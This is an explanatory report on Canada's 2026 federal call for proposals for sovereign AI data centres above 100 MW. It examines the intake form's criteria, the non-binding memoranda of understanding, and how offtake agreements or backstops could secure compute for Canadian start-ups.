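# Canada's 2026 call for proposals for sovereign large-scale AI data centres

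## What is a sovereign AI data centre, and why does Canada want more of them?

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. It is sovereign if the host country has some control over it. Canada has few AI data centres, sovereign or not. From January 15 to February 15, 2026, the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), invited Canadian firms and consortia to propose new ones. On the web page for the call, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* (2026), ISED asked for sites with planned capacity above 100 megawatts (MW), "designed to serve a broad spectrum of Canadian clients". Companies with promising projects might receive a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which comes with no funding and is a non-binding statement of what they and the government intend to work on together.

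### Megawatts and chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, do most of the work in an AI data centre. The US firm Nvidia designs most of them. The processing power they supply is called compute. GPUs working on the same model have to swap data constantly, so engineers pack them close together in tall cabinets, or racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kW.

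Most of the other differences follow from that one. An AI rack produces too much heat for the fans and air conditioning that cool an ordinary server room. Instead, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the room. To release the heat outdoors, the operator either evaporates water in a cooling tower or blows air over refrigerator coils. The second method uses much less water.

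Power also tends to be the limiting factor. An owner can replace old chips every few years, but can't easily get more electricity than the grid connection or on-site power plant can deliver. The industry therefore gives a data centre's size in megawatts (MW), which measure the rate of electricity use. One megawatt is 1,000 kW, and 1,000 MW is a gigawatt (GW).

Each GPU uses about 2 kW, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment, so a 100 MW data centre can run about 50,000 GPUs (100,000 kW ÷ 2 kW).

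Two kilowatts per GPU is a rounded and slightly low estimate. Each GPU in the Nvidia rack, with its share of the server around it, draws at least 100 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.4 kW. Epoch AI estimates that network switches and other computing equipment add 14 per cent to this, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4 at peak. That makes about 2.2 kW per GPU, or 45,000 GPUs on 100 MW. *NVIDIA Pours $100 Billion Into OpenAI in Data Center Push* recounts an interview in which Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, equated 10 GW with 4 to 5 million GPUs, or 2 to 2.5 kW each. The trade news site Cartt.ca reports that the Canadian telecom company Telus plans more than 60,000 GPUs on more than 150 MW in British Columbia, or roughly 2.5 kW each. "100 MW" can reasonably be taken to mean 40,000 to 50,000 GPUs.

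These figures can be misread because a developer may quote either the power that reaches the computers or the power that the whole site draws, which Epoch AI estimates is 1.4 times as much. ISED's page for the call does not specify which one counts towards the 100 MW.

Either way, the smallest project that ISED would consider is at least four times the size of an ordinary data centre, and perhaps twenty times. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put the average data centre at 5 to 10 MW in *What the data centre and AI boom could mean for the energy sector* (2024). Its later *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* gives 10 to 25 MW for a conventional site and compares the yearly electricity consumption of a large AI site with that of 100,000 households.

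Canada's existing data centres are mostly small. The Logic, a business news outlet, counted more than 300 operating in the country, and the law firm BLG (2026) puts their live capacity at 1.4 GW in September 2025, an average of under 5 MW each. The United States had 40.6 GW by early 2026, which is 29 times Canada's capacity for about eight times the population.

Shandal, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure*, a report for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimate that 0.3 GW (300 MW) of Canada's 1.4 GW of data centre capacity serves AI. That is enough for about 150,000 GPUs at 2 kW each. One project at the call's minimum size would increase this AI capacity by a third. The total would still be modest by American standards, since the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, planned to expand that campus alone to 1.2 GW. Shandal and colleagues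 expect the 3.5 to 4 GW of projects already announced in Canada to cost $80 to 110 billion before any grid upgrades, or more than $2 billion per 100 MW.

### What makes compute sovereign

Sovereign compute is compute that a country controls to some degree, through ownership, location, operation or law. A country can have some of these without the others. In December 2024 the federal government awarded $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, to help it pay for compute at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* (Hemmadi, 2025) notes that the builder was CoreWeave of New Jersey. Neither a Canadian location nor data residency, the requirement that data stay inside the country, determines who owns the machines or which governments can give the operator orders. ISED asked applicants about ownership and control, data residency, and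 their use of Canadian vendors, according to the law firm Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026). The government's national AI strategy, published in June 2026, says the infrastructure must be "operated under Canadian control and Canadian law". Complete control is impossible because almost all GPU manufacturing happens abroad, and people disagree about how much control is enough to call compute sovereign.

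### The government's reasons

The case for building AI data centres in Canada has to rest on who can get compute, at what price and under whose law, because speed is little reason to build at home. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. For most purposes, a user in Toronto would not notice whether the GPUs were in Quebec or Virginia.

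The oldest argument for more of these centres is that Canada is short of compute. In early 2024, *Can Canada Compute* (2024), by the Toronto policy institute the Dais, warned that the country had the talent and algorithms for AI but not enough compute. The federal government took up the argument that June, when it opened a consultation on how to spend the $2 billion it had just set aside for a compute strategy. The Government of Canada (2024) wrote that too little domestic capacity left researchers and firms exposed to "fragile international supply chains" and to problems with cost, security of access and the privacy of Canadian data. One witness told Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Canadian companies were buying compute mainly from US cloud providers and that academics "literally don't have access" to machines of that class.

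Two years later, the complaint had hardly changed. Most small and medium-sized firms that build AI products "have no affordable domestic option", according to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, June 2026). In November 2026, Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab told the technology news site BetaKit, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price" (*Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, 2026).

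The size of the shortage is much less clear. In its strategy, the government said Canada will need 5.5 GW of AI compute for commercial users by 2030, but did not name the analysis behind the figure. Shandal and colleagues estimate the need at 1.3 GW. The figures probably differ largely because they count different customers. The 5.5 GW covers commercial users in general, and the government expects much of the capacity to come from hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, which would serve both Canadian and foreign customers from Canada. The 1.3 GW covers only Canadian workloads. Shandal and colleagues think Canada could add 1.7 to 6.7 GW for export, for a total of 3 to 8 GW. The government's figure is about in the middle of that range.

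If Canadian users need 1.3 GW by 2030 and companies build the 3.5 to 4 GW they have already announced, Canada is not heading for a shortage of data centres as such. Shandal and colleagues have a stake in the question, since two of the seven authors run a power producer and a private equity firm, and their report argues for building more. This makes their modest estimate of domestic need more credible, but it is a reason to be more sceptical of their export figures.

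Canadian startups could still struggle to get computing capacity. A developer needs large purchase commitments before lenders will finance a site, and with demand this high it can choose its customers. BetaKit explained in the same article that a wealthy foreign firm with a strong credit rating is a safer choice than a young domestic company with little cash. Adding capacity in Canada won't fix that by itself, which is presumably one reason ISED wanted sites that serve many kinds of Canadian clients.

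Dependence on US providers is a separate worry, and easier to document. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85 per cent of Canada's public cloud market, according to Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project figures cited by Global News. Cloud services include much besides AI, but the government conceded in its strategy that the country's AI data centres are also "largely foreign-owned and controlled". Hemmadi reports that the government itself keeps some of its data with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and that the innovation department thought it would need up to three years to move its own computing off Amazon Web Services, to which the likely alternatives were other hyperscalers.

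Because of this dependence, ministers fear that a foreign government could force a cloud company to hand over Canadian data or switch off its service. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, had the first risk in mind in September 2025 when he said that Canadians' sensitive data should be "free from coercion", as quoted in BetaKit's *Feds call for proposals to build large-scale data centres in Canada*. The strategy describes the second risk, that of platforms "that can be restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". It doesn't name the government, but the implied one is the United States. In a May 2025 joint statement welcoming the AI building plans of Bell and Telus, Solomon and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, had complained of "unjustified tariffs" from the United States and, in the same sentence, spoken of sovereignty "at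 this time of crisis" (Government of Canada, 2025).

Fear of coercion justifies less data-centre capacity than the other reasons do. It applies most strongly to sensitive data and essential services, which need only some of the capacity a whole AI industry would use. Solomon seemed to accept this at a November 2025 conference that Hemmadi covered, saying the government's strict criteria for its own data "will require some data centres", but "we are not here to necessarily support a huge industry."

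By May 2026 the government's emphasis was broader. In a news release announcing work with Telus on a project in British Columbia, Solomon argued that Canada could not compete in the AI economy without the infrastructure, and spoke of keeping data, intellectual property and "economic advantage" in the country (Government of Canada, 2026). These industrial policy goals can justify far more data centre capacity than protecting government files can.

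### The mandate in Budget 2025

Ottawa had first planned a more expensive approach. In December 2024, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government committed $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, hoping to generate $45 billion in projects. Hemmadi reports that the program never launched, and that Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, did not revive it in his first budget, on November 4, 2025.

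Carney's government instead gave Solomon a mandate to negotiate. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025* (2025) says the minister "will engage with industry to identify new promising AI infrastructure projects" and then "enter into Memoranda of Understanding" with them. The government also said it intends to let the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a federal lender and investor, put money into AI infrastructure.

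The mandate came with no budget of its own. The costing table lists $946 million for AI over five years, nearly all of it for two other items: $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, mainly for research, and about $21 million for Statistics Canada to measure the use of AI.

The budget sentence is also less specific than later official accounts suggest. It doesn't mention sovereignty, data centres or a minimum size, and it doesn't describe the memoranda as non-binding. Yet in its May 2026 news release, the government wrote that it had used the budget to signal its intent to find "a limited number of large-scale sovereign commercial AI data centre projects". Most of those adjectives first appeared in the January call. Solomon's mandate was broad enough to allow such projects, but it would also have allowed a program with smaller sites or foreign owners.

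Companies were already proposing data centres to the government before the call opened. The day before the budget, Solomon said the government was seeing "dozens and dozens of data-centre term sheets", or outlines of proposed deals, and many requests for a backstop, meaning a promise to cover losses if a borrower or customer fails to pay. ISED issued the public call "to better understand, compare, and assess the opportunities", according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The call opened ten weeks after the budget and gave everyone with a project the same questionnaire and one month to complete it.

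## What did the call ask applicants to show?

Companies had to request an intake form from ISED by email and email it back by February 15, 2026. The law firm Torys, writing for its clients 20 days before the deadline, called the timeline "aggressive". A month is long enough to describe a data centre but not to find a site, negotiate for power and line up customers, so the call suited companies that had already started this work.

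### Eligibility and size

ISED invited "qualifying Canadian firms and consortia" but defined neither "qualifying" nor "Canadian" on the call page. On the form, it asked whether the lead applicant was a subsidiary and, if so, for its parent's city and country, which suggests that it expected some applicants to have foreign owners. Torys thought the form left open what kind of organisation could lead a project. DLA Piper's *Government of Canada launches call for proposals* (2026), another law firm's guide, describes a call to "domestic firms and consortia" but cites no rule that would exclude the Canadian arm of a foreign company.

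The size threshold was "total planned capacities greater than 100 megawatts". The plural "capacities" suggests that a company could add several sites together, say three of 40 MW each. The form fits this reading, since ISED asked there for the project's "location(s)" and the address of its largest portion. The capacity only had to be planned, and ISED set no date by which it had to be running, so a developer with a small first project could qualify by counting later phases that it had yet to finance.

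### Seven criteria and four preferences

ISED said it would judge proposals on seven criteria, and gave only their names on the call page. Torys matched each one to questions on the form:

- Economic and ecosystem benefit: jobs, innovation, intellectual property that stays in Canada, and service to Canadian customers.
- Indigenous participation: ownership, co-development or other opportunities for Indigenous communities, and consultation with those the project would affect.
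- Sovereignty factors: ownership and control, the location of headquarters and staff, data residency, and the use of Canadian vendors.
- Energy considerations: electricity and water needs, the source of the power, and the steps taken to secure it.
- Performance capabilities: the size of the facility, its GPUs, its network and its reliability.
- Readiness level: zoning, permits, stage of development and construction schedule.
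- Project cost and structure: capital costs, the federal support the applicant wants, and any other public funding.

ISED also said it would prefer projects with a clear path to completion, Indigenous participation, low environmental impact and as many Canadian partners and suppliers as possible. Canadian ownership comes under the sovereignty criterion rather than these preferences. Environmental impact has no criterion of its own, but DLA Piper places it under energy. In the last criterion, DLA Piper takes "structure" to include who owns the project, while Torys takes it to mean how the project is financed.

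Neither the call page nor the form gives weights or a scoring method. An applicant couldn't tell whether a fully Canadian-owned site running on natural gas would rank above a partly foreign-owned one running on hydroelectricity, or whether the preferences earned points or were used only to decide between close competitors.

The same department was more specific three months later, when it sought a builder for a public supercomputer under the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). ISED's *Program guide* for SCIP assigns 60 per cent of the score to technical execution and 40 per cent to fit with the program's priorities, and describes dozens of categories that assessors will consider. ISED may have given more detail because SCIP applicants were competing for a large federal contribution, while the January call was a search for companies to negotiate with. Still, without weights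 for the January call, outsiders will find it hard to check whether ISED chose the best proposals.

### The yes-or-no questions

ISED began the form with questions about the applicant, including the name and percentage holding of each shareholder. Under the heading "project readiness assessment", it then asked seven yes-or-no questions, most of which set a low standard.

| ISED's question, shortened | The least that would justify a "yes" |
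|---|---|
| Will a Canadian-controlled organisation have majority control of the project? | A bare majority, with foreign investors holding the rest |
| Will all the data that the project processes be domiciled in Canada? | All of it, though ISED did not define "domiciled" |
| Do you have electricity supply agreements? | Negotiations with a supplier |
| Do you have water supply agreements? | Negotiations with a supplier |
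| Does the site have its zoning and permits? | An application under way |
| Have you identified Canadian vendors for the technology? | Names of vendors for some parts of it |
| Have you identified tenants? | The name of a likely customer, with no lease |

A developer could truthfully answer "yes" to the last five questions before signing any contract. Even the control question could get a "yes" when Canadians own only a minority of the project. If control follows share ownership, a company that is 51 per cent Canadian-owned could control a project by owning 51 per cent of it, although Canadians would own only about 26 per cent (0.51 × 0.51). This is presumably why ISED also asked for the shareholders' percentages.

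ISED let applicants justify any "no" answers in an optional box below the seven questions, with a limit of 1,500 characters, or about 250 words. On the face of the form, then, a "no" did not disqualify anyone. Some "no" answers would be easy to justify, since a site that generates its own power may have no electricity supplier, and one that cools its chips without evaporating water may need little more than an ordinary municipal connection. But the box covered all seven questions, so an applicant could also explain why the project would have a foreign majority owner or would process some data abroad, which means that neither Canadian control nor data residency was an absolute condition.

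The form that applicants saw in January included no warning that proposals without Canadian control would be rejected, though assessors may have rejected all of them. "Requirements" is therefore too strong a word in ISED's June 2026 briefing for the minister, which described the call as one for data centres that "meet strong data and compute sovereignty requirements".

SCIP had a firmer rule on ownership and control. According to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), ISED would screen applications for Canadian ownership or enforceable control before scoring them. Torys adds that SCIP applicants only had to "prioritize" keeping data in Canada. The January form was more demanding on that point because its question covered all of the data.

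### Ownership, chips and power

Most of the form consisted of written answers, usually limited to 3,000 characters, or about 500 words. Assessors could use these to test the boxes an applicant had ticked. A "yes" on electricity, for example, could mean a signed contract or a first meeting. Later in the form, ISED asked what steps the applicant had taken to secure power, including getting a grid connection (interconnection).

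The same question covered the source of the electricity, whether the site would be on or off the grid, any contracts to buy renewable power, and carbon intensity (the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity). In the section on timelines, ISED asked whether applicants had allowed for slow deliveries of equipment "including gas turbines", so it evidently expected some of them to burn natural gas on site.

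ISED did not ask applicants how their projects would affect other customers' electricity bills. It addressed this in September 2026, almost seven months after the call closed, in *Government of Canada launches Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026).

Applicants also had to describe their "technology stack", meaning all the layers of equipment and software from the building's infrastructure up, and name any Canadian suppliers. Here ISED asked whether the project would own its GPUs or rent space to tenants who bring their own, which is called co-location. In co-location, the data centre's owner provides the building, power and cooling, while the tenant owns the chips and decides what to run on them. A Canadian company could therefore answer "yes" on majority control even if its building were full of foreign companies' machines.

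The main sovereignty question was open-ended. ISED asked who would own the facility, who would control or have access to it and its data, and who the intended clients were. It did not ask which foreign laws might apply to the operator, though the parent company's location suggests which ones might.

More surprisingly, ISED did not ask what share of the capacity would go to Canadian users, or at what price. Applicants could volunteer this when describing their clients or the project's benefits to Canada, but a direct question would have let assessors compare proposals on the point that mattered most to small Canadian firms.

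The section on benefits had two questions. One asked about economic benefits, with jobs, exports and retained intellectual property among the examples. The other asked how the project would benefit Indigenous communities and how the applicant had consulted them or planned to. An assessor could use the answer to tell a project partly owned by a First Nation from one whose developer had only scheduled a meeting.

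### Workloads and cross-checks

ISED headed one part of the form "Key IT workloads", but the answers it wanted describe the machinery and not the work. It asked for five things:

- the IT load, or the power that the computers draw;
- the size of the whole facility in megawatts;
- the number and type of GPUs;
- the network's throughput, or how much data it can carry;
- the tier rating, a grade for how well a data centre keeps running through equipment failures and maintenance.

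These numbers allow simple checks. If an applicant promised 80,000 GPUs on a 100 MW site, for example, there would be 1.25 kW per GPU, less than the 1.4 kW that each GPU in a standard Nvidia rack draws before any cooling. The applicant would have to be planning to use chips that draw less power, or have made a mistake.

ISED asked for both the IT load and the facility size, which also let assessors see the two figures that "100 MW" could refer to. But applicants with 80 MW of computers on a 110 MW site had to guess whether they qualified.

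### Measures of efficiency

The ratio between those two figures is close to the industry's standard measure of energy efficiency, power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the total energy a data centre uses over a period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site that uses 120 gigawatt-hours in a month, 100 of them for computing, has a PUE of 1.2. The other 20 go to cooling, fans, pumps and electrical losses. A perfect score is 1.0. eu-LISA's *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a factsheet from the European Union agency that runs border and justice databases, gives an EU average of 1.36.

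Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of energy used by its computing equipment. The EU average is 0.32, according to eu-LISA. Computers drawing 100 MW around the clock use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so at the EU average the site would need about 280 million litres of water a year (876 million × 0.32).

ISED listed both measures as examples of "relevant performance metrics" in its question about environmental sustainability. An assessor needs both because an operator can improve one at the expense of the other. Cooling a building by evaporating water uses less electricity than refrigeration does, so it tends to lower the PUE and raise the WUE. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* also makes this point.

 

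WUE figures are hard to compare, however. That 2026 analysis, which Amazon Web Services funded, covers the twenty largest data centre operators, seven of which publish no WUE. Some of the others count all the water they withdraw, while some count only what they consume, mostly through evaporation. Operators rarely say how much of their water is recycled wastewater. WUE also leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the site's electricity.

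ISED did not tell applicants which method to use to calculate their figures. For PUE, at least, a standard exists. The international standards body published a new edition in January 2026, with rules for measuring the ratio and handling on-site power generation (ISO, 2026). But most applicants were describing buildings that did not exist yet, so their figures would be design targets, and a developer that promised a PUE of 1.15 might end up with 1.3.

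The remaining measures on ISED's list are carbon emissions per unit of computing energy, the share of energy from renewable sources, and the share of energy that the operator reuses, for example by heating nearby buildings with waste heat. eu-LISA reports that most data centres still reuse almost none of their energy.

### Cost and the plan without federal money

ISED asked for the project's total capital cost and, separately, the cost of its IT equipment, which is usually the larger part of the total. Torys cites an estimate by the investment firm Brookfield that a very large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build and more than $30 million per megawatt to fill with computing equipment. A developer whose tenants bring their own GPUs could therefore report about a quarter of the total cost that a developer who buys them would report for the same number of megawatts. Assessors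 would have to read the cost figures alongside the answer on co-location.

Applicants also had to state what support they wanted or what role they saw for the federal government, justify the need for it, and explain how they would proceed "in the event Federal funding does not materialize". While the call was open, an ISED spokesperson told BetaKit that the department had not allocated any funding to the projects and that the $2 billion compute strategy would not pay for them.

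A strong answer to one of these questions could weaken the answer to another. Applicants who could easily build without Ottawa had a weak case for federal help, but those who needed that help to build at all would struggle to show a clear path to completion. The best answer was probably that the project would go ahead anyway, but that federal help would make it faster, larger or more useful to Canadians.

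At the end of the form, applicants had to certify that cooperation with the federal government "is a significant factor in a decision to proceed with a project". Read literally, this meant that a company could not sign if it had already decided to build with or without Ottawa. ISED probably wanted some assurance that its involvement would make a difference, but a signature is weak evidence of that, since every applicant had to give one.

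ISED also asked about provincial support, lenders and investors, and any dealings with other federal programs. The answers would show whether anyone else had committed money and whether the applicant was seeking support for the same project from more than one federal program.

### What ISED did with the forms

The form had room for about 51,000 characters, or some 8,000 words. ISED received more than 160 proposals, so it could have had over a million words to read. It told applicants that it would use AI to help summarise the proposals. Neither the call page nor the form mentions using AI to score them, names the system, or explains how staff would check the summaries.

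Applicants did not have to attach any evidence at this stage, though ISED reserved the right to ask for more documents. SCIP applicants, by contrast, had to supply three years of financial statements and proof of their energy supply. The claims in the January forms were therefore largely unverified, and ISED would have to do much of the checking afterwards.

By submitting a form, applicants agreed that ISED could share it with provincial and municipal governments and other federal bodies, including the Canada Infrastructure Bank, the export credit agency Export Development Canada and the Major Projects Office. The certification went further than the call page and also let ISED share information with companies and non-profit organisations. Provinces matter because they regulate most of the electricity system. Torys warned applicants that new laws in Ontario and Alberta would affect whether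 and on what terms a data centre could connect to the grid, regardless of the federal government's view of the proposal.

ISED could also refer projects outside the call's scope to other programs. It named the Canada Infrastructure Bank and the AI Compute Challenge, a $700 million program to support private AI data centres and the companies that use them. So a developer with a good 60 MW project had some reason to apply, even though the project was below the call's threshold.

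The public has learned little about what the submitted forms contained. After the call closed, Senator Katherine Hay asked in *Question Period* how many proposals were Canadian-controlled "end to end". Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, declined to comment on individual submissions, although Hay had asked only for a total. Asked about the criteria, he described systems located and governed in Canada, in nearly the same words as ISED's definition of sovereign compute for SCIP. The January form contains no such definition.

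## What can a selected project get from the government?

In the call, ISED directly offered only an MOU, which commits the government to very little. On the intake form, ISED called it "non-binding" and said its purpose would be "to explore mechanisms" for establishing a large sovereign data centre. A spokesperson told BetaKit in January that the MOUs are not contracts. Under Canadian law, two parties form a contract only if they intend to be legally bound. If either the government or the company dropped the project after signing a non-binding MOU, the other normally could not sue.

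An MOU doesn't cover a developer's expenses during talks with the government. Applicants had to certify that they incurred project costs at their own "sole risk". Before construction, those costs can include land, engineering studies and deposits for a grid connection. In May 2026, when Solomon announced the first project to advance, the Government of Canada wrote that "No funding has yet been committed or distributed." meadowlakeNOW's *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C.* (2026), a Canadian Press story, connects that announcement to the federal $2 billion for AI compute, but ISED had already ruled out using that money for these projects.

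Solomon could not have promised much in an MOU, because federal payments need Parliament's authority and the 2025 budget gave him a mandate to negotiate but no new capital to offer.

### Access to federal lenders and agencies

An MOU may still be worth having because of the introductions that come with it. Four of the federal bodies with which ISED could share a proposal might matter to a developer:

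- The Canada Infrastructure Bank lends to and invests in infrastructure that earns revenue, alongside private investors. It can accept a lower return or slower repayment than a commercial lender would.
- Export Development Canada offers loans, guarantees and insurance to Canadian companies that sell abroad. It could, for example, insure a data centre against a foreign customer's failure to pay.
- The Canada Development Investment Corporation manages investments that the federal government owns. One of its subsidiaries guarantees loans to Indigenous groups that want to buy a share of a major project.
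- The Major Projects Office, which the government set up in 2025, helps projects of national importance through federal approvals and coordinates their financing. It is not a lender.

An MOU does not oblige any of these bodies to help a company, and the lenders make their own credit decisions. Export Development Canada's usual business is a slightly odd match for data centres meant to serve Canadian clients. The Indigenous loan guarantees fit better, since ISED was looking for Indigenous participation and a First Nation often has to borrow to buy a stake. The Canada Infrastructure Bank is probably the most useful of the four for a site that needs several billion dollars, but it invests in sectors that ministers choose, and in the 2025 budget the government had said only that it intended to add AI infrastructure to them.

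The Major Projects Office can speed up federal approvals, but a data centre's hardest approvals usually come from municipalities, which control zoning, and provinces, which control most of the electricity. British Columbia, for example, makes data centres compete for power. *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C.* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that BC Hydro, the provincial utility, offered data centres up to 400 MW in total in its first two-year allocation. Telus had secured 85 MW for a project that it wants to expand to 150 MW. Federal officials can tell a province that they think a project is important, and the two governments can try to align their timetables, but an MOU with Ottawa doesn't entitle a project to provincial power.

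The other possible benefit is a signal to investors. A bank can infer from an MOU that officials have compared the project with many others and liked it. Companies can publicize this straight away. On the day of the May announcement, TELUS (2026) wrote that it, the property developer Westbank and the government "are working together" on the project. It is doubtful how much a lender would care, because the government had not promised to buy anything or cover any losses. Those are the promises that would change the lender's odds of being repaid.

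When the government tabled the 2025 budget, a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa would work out with each developer what incentives and financing it needed, which could include a revenue guarantee or an agreement to buy compute for government use. According to Hemmadi, Solomon also signalled before May that the government might buy compute for its own needs. Hemmadi adds that the Strategic Response Fund, a federal fund for industry, has money for AI infrastructure. The MOU is best understood as permission to start negotiating for this kind of support.

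Case-by-case deals let the government match its help to what each project lacks, such as power or customers. But they are hard for outsiders to judge, because there is no standard offer to compare them with, and the government disclosed neither an amount nor terms when it announced its work with Telus.

### Why small firms can't reserve compute

Developers often pay for large infrastructure through project finance, in which lenders rely on the project's own income for repayment and have little or no claim on the parent company's other assets. If the data centre stands empty, the lenders lose money, so they want contracts with creditworthy customers in place before construction begins. Torys (2026) noted in its spring quarterly that project-finance deals for data centres, cell towers and fibre networks were appearing in Canada, though the country "still lags the US by a wide margin".

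A large foreign technology company can sign such a contract easily. A start-up might want 1 MW, or about 500 GPUs. At $10 million per megawatt per year (explained in the example below), a five-year reservation would cost $50 million. A company that has raised $20 million from investors can't credibly promise that, and may not know whether it will exist in five years. Even if it signed, a lender would place little reliance on the contract.

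A start-up needs compute to build a product and win customers, but no one will treat it as a reliable buyer of compute until it has customers and revenue. Sean Mullin, who helped design the $2 billion compute strategy and is a former lead economic adviser to the prime minister, told BetaKit this was a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem."

BetaKit expects the government to gather start-ups into pools and guarantee that someone will pay for the compute they have reserved. Pooling alone would reduce the developer's risk somewhat, because losing one of twenty equal tenants would cut its income by 5 per cent, while losing a sole tenant would cut off all of it. But AI start-ups tend to run into trouble together. A fall in venture capital, or a free model that makes their products unnecessary, could cause half the pool to fail in the same year. A lender would therefore want a guarantee from someone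 outside the industry.

The federal government is about as creditworthy as a customer can be, and it can use its credit to help the start-ups in two main ways.

In an offtake agreement, the government promises to buy a stated amount of compute at a stated price. It usually has to pay whether or not it uses the compute. It could run its own software on the machines or resell the time to start-ups.

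With a backstop, the start-ups sign the contracts themselves, and the government promises to cover some or all of the developer's loss if the start-ups don't pay. A revenue guarantee, the term the official used in 2025, is a broad kind of backstop in which the government makes up the difference if the developer's income falls below an agreed level for any reason.

Both tools address a shortage of reliable customers, whereas the loans and equity in Trudeau's abandoned $15 billion plan would have addressed a shortage of capital. If Mullin is right about the problem, cheaper capital alone would have done little for start-ups, because a developer with a federal loan would still prefer to rent to Microsoft.

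### The pledge of 500 MW

In Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on November 5, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW of sovereign compute "through new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements", as quoted by BetaKit. These tools are meant to attract private capital.

Five hundred megawatts would be enough for about 250,000 GPUs, and is more than the 300 MW of AI capacity that Canada had when Shandal and colleagues counted it. It is 38 per cent of the 1.3 GW that they think Canadian users will need by 2030, but only 9 per cent of the government's forecast of 5.5 GW. Mullin told BetaKit that 500 MW "would be quite a lot right now" but might be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. He thought the target reasonable.

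The government has promised to provide access to compute, which doesn't necessarily require building 500 MW of new data centres. It could keep the promise by guaranteeing start-ups 50 MW in each of ten large sites whose other tenants are foreign. BetaKit notes that the total could be spread over several projects and years. The quoted sentence doesn't mention the January call, so a company with an MOU may be well placed to ask for a guarantee but isn't automatically entitled to one.

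Four days after the budget, BetaKit wrote that the plan's exact nature still appeared to be under development. Later that month, the government changed a related program, the $1 billion AI Compute Access Fund, which subsidises companies' computing bills. Nichols (2026), in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access Fund*, reports that the fund will now cover 80 per cent of the cost of compute from sovereign providers. This makes compute much cheaper for a start-up, but it doesn't assure a developer that the start-up will still be there in year four.

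### What the government would pay: a hypothetical example

Suppose a developer builds a 100 MW data centre and a group of start-ups reserves 20 MW of it for five years. The project and its prices are invented, and the federal government has not published any terms like these.

A cost comes first. The Brookfield estimate that Torys cites adds up to roughly $40 million per megawatt for the building and its computing equipment. Torys does not give the currency. Brookfield normally reports in US dollars, in which case the Canadian figure would be more than a third higher. Brookfield also invests in data centres, so it would be good to have a more neutral number, but the Canadian ones come from interested parties too:

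| Source of the estimate | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Brookfield, taken as Canadian dollars | about $40 million |
| Bell's Saskatchewan plan ($50 billion for 1.2 GW, as BetaKit reports it) | about $42 million |
| Shandal and colleagues ($80 to 110 billion for 3.5 to 4 GW) | about $23 to 28 million |

The last estimate may be lower because some developers announce only the cost of the building, and their tenants pay for the chips. At $40 million per megawatt, the 100 MW site costs $4 billion, and the start-ups' part costs $800 million.

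The price of the compute has to cover the equipment, which costs $30 million per megawatt, and the building, which costs $10 million per megawatt. If the equipment lasts five years and the building twenty, the developer must recover $6 million per megawatt each year for the equipment and $0.5 million for the building. Electricity, staff, interest and profit add $3.5 million, bringing the price to $10 million per megawatt per year. With 500 GPUs per megawatt, this comes to about $2.30 per GPU per hour. The start-ups' 20 MW costs $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years.

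If some of the start-ups fail and a quarter of the demand disappears, 5 MW that should earn $50 million a year will have no customer.

Under an offtake agreement, the government has promised to buy all 20 MW and resells it to the start-ups at cost. It still owes the developer $200 million a year but collects only $150 million from the remaining start-ups. Under a backstop, the remaining start-ups pay the developer directly, and the government owes only the shortfall. In both cases, someone can look for new customers for the unused 5 MW, perhaps at a discount.

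| Situation | Government pays per year | Government collects per year | Net cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offtake, full demand | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| Offtake, 5 MW left empty | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| Offtake, 5 MW resold at half price | $200 million | $175 million | $25 million |
| Backstop, full demand | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Backstop, 5 MW left empty | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
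| Backstop, 5 MW resold at half price | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |

The net cost is the same under both tools, even though the government handles $200 million a year under an offtake agreement and may handle nothing under a backstop. With an offtake agreement, the government holds the 2,500 idle GPUs and can lend them to a university or use them itself, whereas with a backstop it still pays but the developer keeps the GPUs.

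If compute prices fall while the start-ups stay in business, the government can lose money under an offtake agreement but not under the backstop. Suppose the market price halves. Under the backstop, the start-ups have signed five-year contracts at the old price and must keep paying it, so the government owes nothing unless one of them defaults. Under an offtake agreement, the government might have let them rent by the month, because young companies struggle to commit to five years. They would then refuse to pay more than the market price, and the government would lose $100 million a year, collecting $100 million for compute that cost it $200 million. If prices rose instead, the government would make a profit, provided that it charged the start-ups the higher price.

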